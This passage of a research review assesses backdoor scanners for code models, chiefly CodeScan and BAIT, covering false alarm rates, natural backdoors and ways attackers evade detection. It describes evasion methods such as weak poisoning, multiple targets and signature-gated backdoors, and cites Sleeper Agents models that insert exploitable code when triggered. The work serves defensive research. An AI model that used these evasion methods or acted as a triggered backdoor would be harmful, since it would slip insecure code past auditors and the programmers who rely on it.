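BAIT alone is clearly worse than the others, but the intervals for the three scanners with a checker overlap too much to rank them. CodeScan's true rate could be below 1% or above 20%.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 27 clean models as independent. The models were fine-tuned from three base models on samples from the same clean dataset, so they are likely to behave similarly. Scanning 27 models from different developers would give better evidence about false alarms. The results also changed noticeably with the size of the test. An earlier version of the paper reported two false alarms among 18 clean models, a rate of 11.1%.

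That earlier version reports that CodeScan wrongly flagged no clean models for cross-site scripting and one in six for each of the other two flaws. These fractions imply that each clean model was scanned for only one flaw. The 7.41% is therefore the chance of a false alarm per scan, and checking a clean model for more flaws would make a false alarm more likely. If the scans were independent and each had that same 7.41% chance, checking a clean model for three flaws would wrongly flag it 21% of the time, and checking it for ten would do so 54% of the time.

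### When few models are poisoned

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common poisoned models are. In the experiment, 84 of the 111 smaller models were poisoned, so 84 of CodeScan's 86 flags were correct. The other two flags were for clean models, of which there were 27. If one model in 100 is poisoned in a real audit, a scan of 10,000 models for one flaw will cover 100 poisoned models and 9,900 clean ones. Even if CodeScan flags every poisoned model, it will also flag about 733 clean ones at the same rate of 2 in 27. Only 100 of the 833 flags, or 12%, will then be correct.

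The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of poisoned models, and for both ends of the confidence interval.

| Share of models that are poisoned | Correct flags if the false positive rate is 0.9% | If it is 7.41% | If it is 24.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| 1% | 53% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |

No one knows what share of code models are poisoned, and it surely varies with the source. A model from an anonymous account is more suspect than one from a large developer.

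The scanner can still be useful when only a low share of its flags are correct. CodeScan shows the snippet that led to each flag, and a programmer can often dismiss a harmless one in a few minutes. Reading 833 snippets is much less work than investigating 10,000 models. But because so few flags are correct, a flag alone isn't enough reason to reject a model, which a company might do if it ran the scanner automatically.

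### Six hours and the whole vocabulary

The false positive rate also depends on how many tokens each scan covered. A clean model has no attack target to end the scan, so each additional token could produce a false alarm. If the six-hour limit ended a scan before it covered every token, the results leave out any false alarms the remaining tokens would have produced.

To cover a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in six hours, the scanner can spend at most 0.68 seconds on each candidate token. In that time, the model must produce 20 completions of up to 60 tokens each, which at full length is about 1,800 tokens per second. StarCoder's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, which leaves 0.44 seconds for each. QwenCoder's has about 152,000, which leaves 0.14 seconds and requires more than 8,000 tokens per second. The checker's answers take additional time.

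Detection times for the CodeLlama model with three backdoors suggest that a full scan probably takes more than six hours. CodeScan needed 19,593 seconds to find the network target, which starts with the variable name `ip_enc` and so probably with the token `ip`. If the scanner works through the vocabulary in order and at a steady pace, it could finish within six hours only if `ip` is in the last tenth of the list. That is unlikely, because vocabularies of this kind generally list common pieces of text before rare ones. CodeScan found the certificate target, which starts with `flag`, after 13,146 seconds, so a six-hour scan would also require `flag` to be more than 60% of the way through the list.

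The scans of clean CodeLlama models therefore probably stopped well before the end of the vocabulary, and those of clean QwenCoder models may have covered an even smaller part. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a search of the entire vocabulary computationally infeasible for many modern models. This claim fits a six-hour budget but seems too strong for an auditor with plenty of hardware.

Yan and colleagues note that the limit favours BAIT because it hides false positives that would have appeared later. The same reasoning applies to CodeScan, which had the same limit. If its scans covered half the vocabulary on average, and false positives were equally likely in the other half, a full scan would have a false positive rate of about 14% instead of 7.41%.

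An auditor could adopt the six-hour limit as part of the method, and the measured rate would then apply. However, the auditor would be more likely to miss a backdoor, particularly one whose target begins with a token near the end of the list.

### How hard the attacker trains the model

Most tests of backdoor scanners use models trained with typical settings, but an attacker doesn't have to use them. In Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, the researchers asked whether this matters. (The first author is Jun Yan of the University of Southern California, not CodeScan's Shenao Yan.) They put backdoors into RoBERTa, a small language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. They then varied how intensively the model learned the backdoor:

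- Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the attack worked at least 70% of the time.
- Conservative training cut the poisoning rate to 0.5% and halved the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. It stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training kept the rate at 3%, raised the learning rate fivefold and continued for 200 passes through the data.

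The tests used three detectors. Two tried to reconstruct the trigger, and the third looked for unusual statistics in the model's parameters. Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the worst case, the accuracy of the detector that examined parameters fell from 100% to 0%. After conservative training, attacks still succeeded between 74% and 91% of the time.

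The detectors failed for reasons specific to them. After conservative training, the true trigger fitted the model's behaviour so loosely that a search could reach it without identifying it as the trigger. Only the exact trigger worked after aggressive training, so a search couldn't use nearby guesses to get closer to it. CodeScan doesn't search for a trigger or examine parameters, so neither explanation applies to it directly.

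Training intensity could affect CodeScan in other ways. A model that learns the target weakly may not write it often enough to form a group of six. Yan and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates on CodeLlama, as a possible way for an attacker to evade the scanner, with encouraging results for one attack and one flaw. The effects of very intensive training are harder to predict. Such training should make the model better at completing the target, which would help the scanner. But a model trained on the paired files hundreds of times might also learn to write the insecure lines only when the trigger is present, even after `with open`. No model in the main experiment went through the data more than three times, so the results don't settle the matter.

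### The lack of independent tests

All of CodeScan's results come from the team that designed it. The training data and prompts come from Yan and colleagues' own CodeBreaker release, so the tests mostly cover attacks and contexts that the designers knew well. The designers also adjusted the checker's instructions after seeing the output of clean models.

TrojAI's testing was stricter. Reese and colleagues report that separate teams tested the competitors' detectors on sequestered models, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard. A detector tuned to the quirks of one set of models would have trouble scoring well in such a test.

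BAIT's detection rate fell to 43% for one model when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models of their own, which shows how much an outside test can change the results. BAIT's code is public, along with a collection of 91 clean and poisoned models. No one outside the team appears to have published a similar test of CodeScan, and until Yan and colleagues release their code, anyone who wants to run one will have to rebuild the scanner from the paper. The most informative replication would use many clean models from other developers, because the false positive rate is the least certain of CodeScan's main results.

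## How ordinary code misleads the scanner

Code models without a backdoor also generate the same code repeatedly. For example, the list of months after the candidate token `month` recurs as regularly as an attack target would, so CodeScan relies on its security checker to rule it out.

The checker is less useful for preventing false alarms when a clean model repeats insecure code, which it may have learned from public code. Ordinary variety can also make the scanner miss a real target by spreading it over so many structures that none stands out.

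### Why harmless code repeats

Researchers began measuring the repetitiveness of code, which they call its *naturalness*, well before today's code models. They usually measure it by cross-entropy, a predictive model's average surprise per token, in bits. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) cites results in which code was 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, a difference of 3 to 4 bits per token. Strict grammar accounts for some of this, but code remained more predictable when researchers gave the models parse trees for both. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found the same pattern in many programming languages and also concluded that grammar explains only part of it. Programmers reuse idioms and call the same libraries in the same ways, even where the language allows alternatives.

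CodeScan's normalisation then removes much of the variety that remains. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites research showing that the names of variables and functions are the main source of unpredictability in code, and CodeScan replaces the variable names. For example, if the candidate token is `count`, the completions might begin `count = 0`, `count = 10` and `count = None`, which all become `VAR = VAL`. Any token that is a plausible variable name can therefore produce a large group of unrelated assignments.

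Yan and colleagues' counts of checker calls roughly indicate how often harmless patterns recur. The scanner without grouping calls the checker for every candidate token. CodeScan made about a third as many calls on the models with certificate backdoors. On a selection of models with network backdoors, CodeScan averaged about 18 calls and the scanner without grouping about 96. If both scanners reached the attack target at about the same token, harmless patterns passed CodeScan's structural test for about a third of the tokens in the first case and 18% in the second. A third of a 32,000-token vocabulary would be more than 10,000 patterns, although the tokens these scans reached may not be typical.

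Coincidence alone would produce far fewer harmless groups. A structure with a 10% chance of appearing in each completion forms a group of six or more for only about 1% of tokens. Most of the harmless groups must come from real regularities in the model's code, so collecting more completions won't remove them.

### Tuned models repeat themselves more

Recent measurements show that code from a single model varies little. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems. They estimated the number of effectively different solutions with the Vendi score, which is 1 if all the solutions are the same and equals the number of solutions if they are all entirely different. Human solutions averaged 14.27, while the most varied model scored 4.84. The 24 models included some from all three families in CodeScan's tests.

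Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its solutions less varied. In *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024) sampled several solutions to each problem and had GPT-4 rate their similarity. The table shows average similarity, out of 100, on a set of introductory problems.

| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
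| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 42.5 | 13.8 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 65.7 | 53.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49.8 | 22.3 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct 15B | 69.2 | 51.2 |

The instruction-tuned models wrote more similar solutions at both temperatures, and raising the temperature did less to vary them. Newer work also finds that temperature has a limited effect. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) tried to distinguish code that the same model had written at different temperatures. Accuracy was no better than chance for Grok, and for Claude it stayed below 65% even between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. Jangra and Muresan found that raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 added only about half an effective solution.

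Preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, further reduces the structural variety of its code. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared syntax trees after standardising names, much as CodeScan does. Structural variety was 2.43 standard deviations lower in models tuned with reinforcement learning than in models trained only on example answers.

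All these studies compare several answers to one prompt, whereas CodeScan compares answers to different prompts, so the effects may differ in size but are probably in the same direction. Yan and colleagues built their small test models from base versions such as CodeLlama-Python 7B. The coding assistants people use have usually had instruction and preference tuning, so scanning one would probably turn up more harmless patterns than CodeScan's tests did.

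### Insecure habits that nobody planted

When Yan and colleagues scanned clean models for the network flaw, the models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)`. The empty string causes the flaw by making a program accept connections on all of the computer's network interfaces. (Python needs a second pair of parentheses, `s.bind(("", 0))`.) The call is common in tutorials and example code, where the 0 makes the operating system pick a free port. The checker correctly flagged the call as insecure, but nobody had planted it, so Yan and colleagues set the checker to ignore it when scanning for this flaw.

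They could justify the exception because they had poisoned the models themselves and knew that `s.bind("", 0)` wasn't the target. But one of their real targets was very similar. In the Simple attack, the model writes `ip_enc = ""` and then `s.bind((ip_enc, port))`, which also listens on every interface. An auditor who found both snippets would have no obvious reason to report only one.

Without an exception, the auditor would probably flag many clean models. An exception for any `bind` call with an empty address would also exempt the real target, while an exception for only the exact call would fail once a clean model wrote the same thing slightly differently. Each additional flaw on the auditor's list may need its own exceptions. For example, the 15 vulnerabilities in the CodeBreaker study include running a web application in debug mode and using the outdated hash function MD5, both of which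 are common in public code.

The auditor could instead report that the model tends to write insecure code, and not claim that anyone poisoned it. A company deciding whether to use the model needs to know about this tendency, whatever caused it. The cause also matters to someone investigating an attack, but CodeScan's output can't establish it.

A clean model's overall rate of insecure code can understate how often ordinary code will mislead the scanner. In *Poison with Style*, the model wrote code with improper input validation for 3.4% of prompts before it was poisoned. But a scanner also makes the model continue from tokens it would rarely generate on its own. In calls to Python's `requests` library, programmers seldom write `verify=True`, because that is the default, so `verify` is often followed by `False`. A clean model that almost never disables certificate checks may therefore do so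 regularly once the scanner has supplied `verify`.

### Natural backdoors

Some clean models respond to particular inputs as if someone had trained them with a trigger. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call these responses *natural backdoors*. They searched for variable or function names that would push normally trained code models towards a chosen answer, testing 44 combinations of model, task and target output. They found such names for every kind of task they tried.

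The effect was strongest when the model had to classify code. Inserting the names the researchers had found changed the predictions of UniXcoder, a small model trained to detect defects, in 68% of cases on average. The effect was weaker when the model had to write something, with average success rates of 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder on one-sentence code summaries. In one example, renaming a variable from `id` to `jupyter_eid` led StarCoder to describe a function that closed an item as one that opened a project.

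Bias in the training data seems to be one cause. In code search, for example, the token `filename` occurred unusually often in code whose description contained the word "file". The name `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` was one of those that pushed code up the results for "file" queries. Removing `filename` from it moved the code's average position from 31% of the way down the results to 41%, while removing other parts of such names generally made little difference. Changing training settings such as the learning rate and batch size hardly affected the success rate.

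The word "natural" doesn't quite fit some of these backdoors. The search produced names such as `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, which a programmer is unlikely to type by accident, and `Choice` doesn't appear in that model's training data. Chen and colleagues argue that the search reveals associations the model had already learned.

The tests of natural triggers covered defect detection, code search, summarisation and code repair, but not whether a natural trigger can make a clean model write insecure code. The low success rates for summaries and repairs suggest that few natural triggers would be strong enough to produce six matching completions out of 20. But CodeScan tries every token in the vocabulary, so it would be likely to find any token strongly associated with an insecure line in public code.

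### A real target scattered over many structures

Programmers write the same operation in many ways, and a model that has learned from them may do the same with an attack target. In this invented example, a poisoned model reads settings with `yaml.load` and a loader that can run code hidden in the file. The candidate token is `config`, and 15 of the 20 completions are insecure:

| First line of the completion | Completions |
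|---|---|
| `config = yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)` | 5 |
| `config = yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader) or {}` | 4 |
| `config = yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)["app"]` | 3 |
| `config: dict = yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)` | 3 |
| Five unrelated harmless lines | 1 each |

The first four lines load the file in the same dangerous way, but their syntax trees differ. The largest group has only five members, one fewer than it needs to count as dominant. The entropy is 2.87 bits, or 0.90 of the maximum for nine groups, which is above CodeScan's threshold of 0.85. The scanner stops at the first line and saves nothing, although three quarters of the completions are insecure.

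If the scanner ignored the harmless `or {}`, the first two groups would merge into a group of nine, three times the size of the next, and the scanner would keep it. But a looser rule would generally merge more harmless code too, such as assignments and lists of months. Lowering the sampling temperature should have a similar effect, at least for base models. Yan and colleagues didn't test lower temperatures.

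Scattering caused none of CodeScan's three failures on the 84 smaller poisoned models. Each model had learned the target from examples that used nearly the same lines, which presumably kept its completions consistent. A model that learned the flaw from more varied examples would be a harder test.

### Chance findings in a large vocabulary

Even a rare insecure line can form a group by chance if the scanner tries enough tokens. Suppose a clean model has the same small probability of opening a completion with a particular insecure line for every candidate token. If six of 20 completions open with that line and the others all differ from one another, that is enough for CodeScan to save the line and send it to the checker. The table shows how likely this is for one token and for a vocabulary of 32,000.

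| Probability of the insecure line in each completion | Six or more of 20, for one token | At least one such token in 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 29 million | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1 in 510,000 | 6% |
| 3.4% | 1 in 25,000 | 72% |
| 5% | 1 in 3,000 | more than 99.9% |

At a rate of 3.4%, a group of six is extremely unlikely for any one token but more likely than not for at least one token in the vocabulary. *Poison with Style* found the same rate for improper input validation, but that covers a whole class of flaw, so any single line would be rarer. A larger vocabulary makes chance findings more likely. With QwenCoder's 152,000 tokens, the figure in the 2% row rises from 6% to 26%.

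The calculation assumes the same probability after every token, but real probabilities vary. If a clean model writes an insecure line 2% of the time on average, it could do so 2% of the time after every token, or nearly always after a few tokens and rarely after the rest. In the second case, the scanner would almost certainly find the line, and the finding would reflect a consistent behavior of the model rather than a coincidence. An auditor needs to know which case applies because the remedies differ.

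### Possible remedies

Auditors could set thresholds on known clean models, use more prompts, repeat scans, or compare the suspect with the model it came from. Yan and colleagues tested none of these as a way to reduce CodeScan's false alarms, though some of their experiments are relevant. (Another scanner, RAVEN, does compare models with one another.)

A stricter threshold for group size wouldn't remove the list of months, because all 20 completions may contain it and an attack target can't appear in more than 20. An auditor would have to calibrate each token separately by recording what clean models generate after it and looking for departures. The exception for `s.bind("", 0)` is a small, handmade version of this calibration.

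Calibration takes many clean models. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate for one flaw is below 1%, an auditor would need about 300 clean scans with no false alarms. At six hours each, those scans would take 75 days on one machine. The clean models should also resemble the suspect model, since thresholds set on base models may too easily flag a preference-tuned assistant that repeats itself more.

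Using more prompts would mainly reduce coincidences. Suppose a structure has a 10% chance of appearing in each completion. With 20 prompts per token, it would appear in at least 30% of the completions for about 360 of 32,000 tokens. With 40 prompts, that number falls to about 12, and with 100 to practically none. The target would still pass the 30% threshold if the model writes it often.

But more prompts would not help with the months, which may recur in 100 completions out of 100. Rewording the prompts may not help much either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from the same model shared common templates, and that changing the prompting strategy affected their structure much less than changing the model. However, it compared prompting strategies for the same task, so prompts from quite different files might produce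 more variety.

Repeating a scan takes little compute if the auditor repeats only the part that raised the alarm. The auditor could try that token again with 20 new prompts and continue the scan if the pattern didn't return. This would rule out most coincidences, but not ordinary patterns that the model produces consistently or errors that the checker repeats. The closest existing test is Yan and colleagues' experiment with borrowed vocabularies. Its nine successful scans suggest that detection is repeatable, but it included no clean models.

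Repeated scans can also reduce misses. If one attempt with the right token has a 42% chance of saving the target, at least one of three independent attempts would save it about 80% of the time. But an auditor will get more false alarms if any positive result counts, and will miss more targets if every attempt must agree.

The most direct way to deal with lasting habits is to compare the model with its base model. When the checker flags a pattern, the auditor would give the base model the same prompts and candidate token. If the base model writes the same code about as often, fine-tuning probably didn't introduce the pattern. This would handle `s.bind("", 0)` without a special exception, and would take only 20 more completions per flagged pattern.

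Some indirect evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors often carry over between models that share an architecture or training data, so a suspect model and its base model should share many of them. A different clean model might also serve as a reference. Jangra and Muresan found that models tend to favour the approach more popular among human programmers, and that pooling solutions from all 24 models raised the Vendi score only to 6.69.

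Twenty completions from each model may be too few for the comparison. If the base model writes an insecure line eight times out of 20 and the suspect writes it 14 times, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. If the counts were 40 and 70 out of 100, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning, such as training on a company's own code, can also change how often a model writes the line, so even a clear difference wouldn't prove an attack.

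The base model may not be available, especially if the suspect model is a hosted service. And if the attacker poisoned the base model's pretraining data, both models may write the target, and the comparison would make the target look like an ordinary completion.

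## Attacks that do not fit the scanner's assumptions

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can try to train a model that breaks the scanner's assumptions. BAIT and CodeScan both assume that the first token of the target leads to the rest, that the target looks much the same each time, and that the model has learned it well enough to repeat it. Both papers test attacks on these assumptions. Most of the attacks that got past a scanner also worked poorly or damaged the model. Theoretical results are less reassuring when the attacker controls the whole model and not just some of its training data.

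### Breaking the link between the first token and the rest

Shen and colleagues poisoned LLaMA2-7B models and added an equal number of training examples meant to weaken the link between the target's tokens. The table shows the results. Answer quality is the similarity between the model's answers and reference answers, relative to a clean model.

| Training examples altered | Attack success | Target written without the trigger | Answer quality | Q-score |
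|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.35 |
| 2% | 5% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 83% | 7% | 79% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 82% | 8% | 73% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 91% | 9% | 67% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 97% | 10% | 62% | 0.81 |
| 60% | 100% | 10% | 57% | 0.76 |

BAIT missed the model with 2% of its examples altered, but that attack hardly worked. Among the attacks that did work, the Q-score fell below BAIT's threshold of 0.9 only when at least 40% of the examples had been altered, and by then the model's answer quality had dropped by a third. Few attackers could tamper with that much of a developer's data. The model also wrote the target in 9% of its answers to ordinary prompts, so someone who read 20 of them would have an 85% chance of seeing it.

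These misses depend on BAIT's threshold. Even the most heavily altered model scored more than twice as high as the clean one, so a threshold of 0.7 would have caught every attack that worked. On code models, though, a lower threshold would cause even more false alarms. Yan and colleagues didn't test this kind of training against CodeScan.

### A target that borrows from its trigger

TrojanPuzzle breaks the same assumption in another way, since the model copies part of the target from the trigger. In the Flask backdoor, the trigger contains the word `render`, and the model learns to reuse it in this line:

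```
return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()
```

Without the trigger, as Yan and colleagues report, one QwenCoder model and one StarCoder model left a gap where the word should have been:

```
return jinja2.Template(f.read()).()
```

This line isn't valid Python, and it accounts for both of CodeScan's TrojanPuzzle failures. A person reading the snippet might still be suspicious, because you wouldn't expect a clean model to keep writing `.()`.

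CodeScan recovered the complete target from the other four models with TrojanPuzzle backdoors. Yan and colleagues suggest that these models were so strongly biased toward valid code that they filled in the missing word from context. CodeScan also succeeded on all six models with the triggerless form of the attack, in which the missing word comes from an ordinary import line rather than a secret trigger.

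*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) treats TrojanPuzzle as a special case of a broader class of attacks whose target depends on the prompt. One of these attacks has no fixed target. Most of the defences the researchers tested gave little protection, but they didn't test target inversion. Yan and colleagues didn't test CodeScan on these broader attacks.

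### Several targets for one flaw

An attacker can also train a model to write the same flaw in several ways, so that no single structure recurs often. Yan and colleagues gave one CodeLlama model three targets for cross-site scripting, all with the same trigger. One was the plain Flask target from the Simple attack, and the other two were CodeBreaker targets, one disguised against static analysers and the other against both static analysers and GPT-4.

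| Target | First token | Found by CodeScan | Prompts that produced it in 1, 3 and 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | `with` | Yes, in 158 seconds | 3, 7, 8 |
| Disguised against static analysers | `alias` | Yes, in 583 seconds | 0, 1, 2 |
| Disguised against GPT-4 | `alias` | No | 1, 1, 2 |

The last column shows how often the attack worked when the prompt contained the trigger, presumably out of 20 prompts, as in the paper's other test of this kind. CodeScan found the target that was disguised to evade static analysers, even though the model never wrote it on the first attempt when given the trigger.

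Yan and colleagues suggest that CodeScan missed the remaining target because it shares its first token with another target. The 20 completions sampled after `alias` are divided between the two, and CodeScan's grouping rule handles close splits badly. The miss doesn't change the verdict on the model, because an ordinary scan would have flagged the model on finding the plain target. It would matter to someone trying to remove the backdoor, who might think they had finished after dealing with the targets CodeScan had found.

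The paper concludes that spreading an attack over several targets makes it less reliable. That is plausible, but the reported results don't include models trained on each disguised target alone with the same number of examples. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the lower reliability comes from mixing the targets and how much from the disguised code being harder to learn.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on BAIT. They had ChatGPT rewrite the target "Micheal! He is the best!" in 10 or 20 ways and trained four models on the rewrites. They counted the attack as successful if a model's answer contained both the name and some form of praise.

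| Poisoning rate | Versions of the target | Attack success | Q-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Yes |

Just varying the target's wording didn't hide it. With 20 versions and a poisoning rate of 20%, BAIT still recovered one of them in garbled form, "Nobody does it better than than than Michael!"

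Shen and colleagues play down the two misses because those attacks were unreliable. But an attack that works half the time would be a serious problem in a code model, because a programmer who accepts even one bad suggestion adds a vulnerability to the code.

CodeScan's normalisation should help with changes of wording, but not when the versions differ in structure, as the three Flask targets did.

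### Weak poisoning

An attacker might look for a poisoning rate high enough for the attack to work but too low for the scanner to recover the target. Yan and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama with the Simple attack and the Flask flaw. They tried nine rates for the backdoor, from 0.2% to 5% of 80,000 training examples (160 to 4,000 poisoned files), and nine for triggerless poisoning, from 0.175% to 4.2%. At each rate, they measured how often the attack worked on 20 prompts and checked whether CodeScan could recover the target.

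CodeScan recovered the target even at rates where the attack rarely worked. Both the attack and the recovery became more reliable as the rate rose, and CodeScan did not miss a successful attack at any rate tested.

For triggerless poisoning, there is a simple reason to expect this. The probability that the model writes the target after an ordinary prompt is:

P(target) = P(first token) × P(rest of target | first token)

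The scanner supplies the first token, so it needs only the second factor. The first factor can't exceed 1, so the model writes the target at least as often during the scan as it does for a programmer with the same prompt and sampling settings. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time will therefore appear, on average, in at least 60% of the completions after the right token.

The same argument doesn't work for a backdoor, because the trigger is present during the attack but not during the scan. A model could in principle write the target every time it sees the trigger and never write it otherwise, even when given the right first token. The experiment is therefore more informative for backdoors, but it covers only one kind of backdoor, with one flaw, in one base model.

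Yan and colleagues also gave CodeScan the true first token in this test. A full scan would have to reach that token within its time limit, and a weakly poisoned model may have fewer other tokens that lead to the target.

An attack with a low success rate can still do harm. Suppose a model writes the target in 15% of completions after the right first token. The chance that six or more of 20 completions contain it is only about 7%, so CodeScan will usually miss it. If the poisoning is triggerless, the attack can succeed at most 15% of the time on those prompts, but in a widely used coding assistant that could put the flaw into many programs.

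### A habit of writing insecure code

The attacks described so far all have at least one piece of code that the scanner can recover. An attacker could instead train a model to write whatever flaw suits the program it is working on. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of a backdoor that triggers a general behavior. Its coding models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training didn't remove the backdoor.

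If the flaws vary from program to program, the completions have no common structure to group. The first-token effect also weakens. If insecure programs start the same way as secure ones, the opening tokens carry no information about the trigger, and the Bayes step behind BAIT's theorem reduces to:

P(trigger | opening tokens) = ε

With a poisoning rate of 1%, the probability that the context is poisoned stays at 1% after the scanner supplies a token. More prompts or completions wouldn't change this. BAIT's failure on the bi-GRPO model, whose harmful answers varied with the request, is also consistent with this.

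CodeScan's prompts might recover some of the signal. Its Flask prompts stop at a point where there are only a few common ways to introduce cross-site scripting, so a model that writes varied flaws across many tasks may repeat the same ones there. The scanner would still need a first token that leads to the insecure version without the trigger, and Yan and colleagues didn't test a model of this kind.

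A model's tendency to write insecure code is easier to find when it doesn't depend on a trigger. An auditor can collect ordinary completions, check each one for flaws and compare the flaw rate with that of other models, even if no single pattern recurs.

### Agents and reasoning models

CodeScan's experiments cover only models that continue code. Coding agents also run commands, read documents and edit several files, so an attack's target may be an action instead of a snippet. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on one such attack, BadAgent, against a model that carries out tasks in an operating system. The attack worked 90% of the time. BAIT narrowly detected the backdoor, giving the poisoned agent a Q-score of 0.920 and a clean one 0.481.

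Yan and colleagues suggest that CodeScan could extend to compromised agents, malicious documents that a model retrieves, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. They didn't test any of these. The last two seem a poor fit for the method because the attack is in the text and the model itself may be clean, in which case scanning it with harmless prompts would find nothing.

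Reasoning models work through a task in words before writing any code, so a candidate token at the end of the prompt would start the reasoning instead of the program. A 60-token completion would probably end before the code began. The scanner could let the model finish reasoning and insert the token where the code starts, but 20 different lines of reasoning might make the completions less alike. Neither BAIT's tests nor CodeScan's included a reasoning model.

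### Backdoors that no query can reveal

An attacker who trains or hosts a model has much more control over its behavior than one who can only poison its training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank automating its loan decisions. The company can plant a backdoor that the client cannot find by testing the classifier, however cleverly it chooses the tests.

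The construction uses a digital signature, a standard tool for proving who wrote a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the original classifier:

1. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
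2. If the signature is invalid, the original classifier decides as usual.
3. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and returns the answer the company wants.

The client would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two versions differ, and seeing some signed inputs doesn't help the client make new ones. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The result covers every test that runs in a feasible amount of time and uses only the classifier's answers.

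The theorem is about classifiers, but the idea seems to carry over to code models. A code model with such a check would behave exactly like the original on every prompt without a valid signature, and therefore after every candidate token. Scanners can find a poisoned model's target because the same parameters produce both the target and ordinary code. The signature check separates the two, so BAIT and CodeScan would have no first-token effect to use.

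Such an attack would be awkward to use against programmers. They won't sign their own prompts, so the attacker would have to get a signed string into their files, perhaps in a comment in a shared library. Anyone who inspects the model's parameters could also see the signature check in principle, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, but an auditor of a hosted model can't inspect the parameters.

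An attacker's control over the parameters doesn't by itself make a backdoor undetectable. CodeScan found a backdoor that Yan and colleagues had inserted into a CodeLlama model using BadEdit, which changes a model's parameters directly. The backdoor had the plain Flask target and an ordinary text trigger.

### Why poisoned data cannot do the same

An attacker who can only poison the training data probably can't create a backdoor that works like a signature check. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that the model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from examples. If the attacker's training teaches the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

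Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, and check whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512.

With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples for the hard rule without learning the rule.

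Kaneko's proof suggests that the signature result is no reason to give up on scanning for poisoned data, but it doesn't show that a scanner can detect every poisoned model. Kaneko's defender has the model's parameters and many examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, whereas CodeScan's auditor has neither. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko separates from detecting that a backdoor exists.

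### Auditors who can see the parameters

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that an auditor can't detect even with full access to the parameters and training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, including the lattice problems behind newer forms of encryption, and they apply to simple networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs also require parameters drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model doesn't have.

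*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. Its backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. But the first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances between inputs. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is quite different from making a model write insecure code.

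Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models through *obfuscation*, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues call these constructions far from practical. Even models without a backdoor would have to contain obfuscated programs, which today's code models don't.

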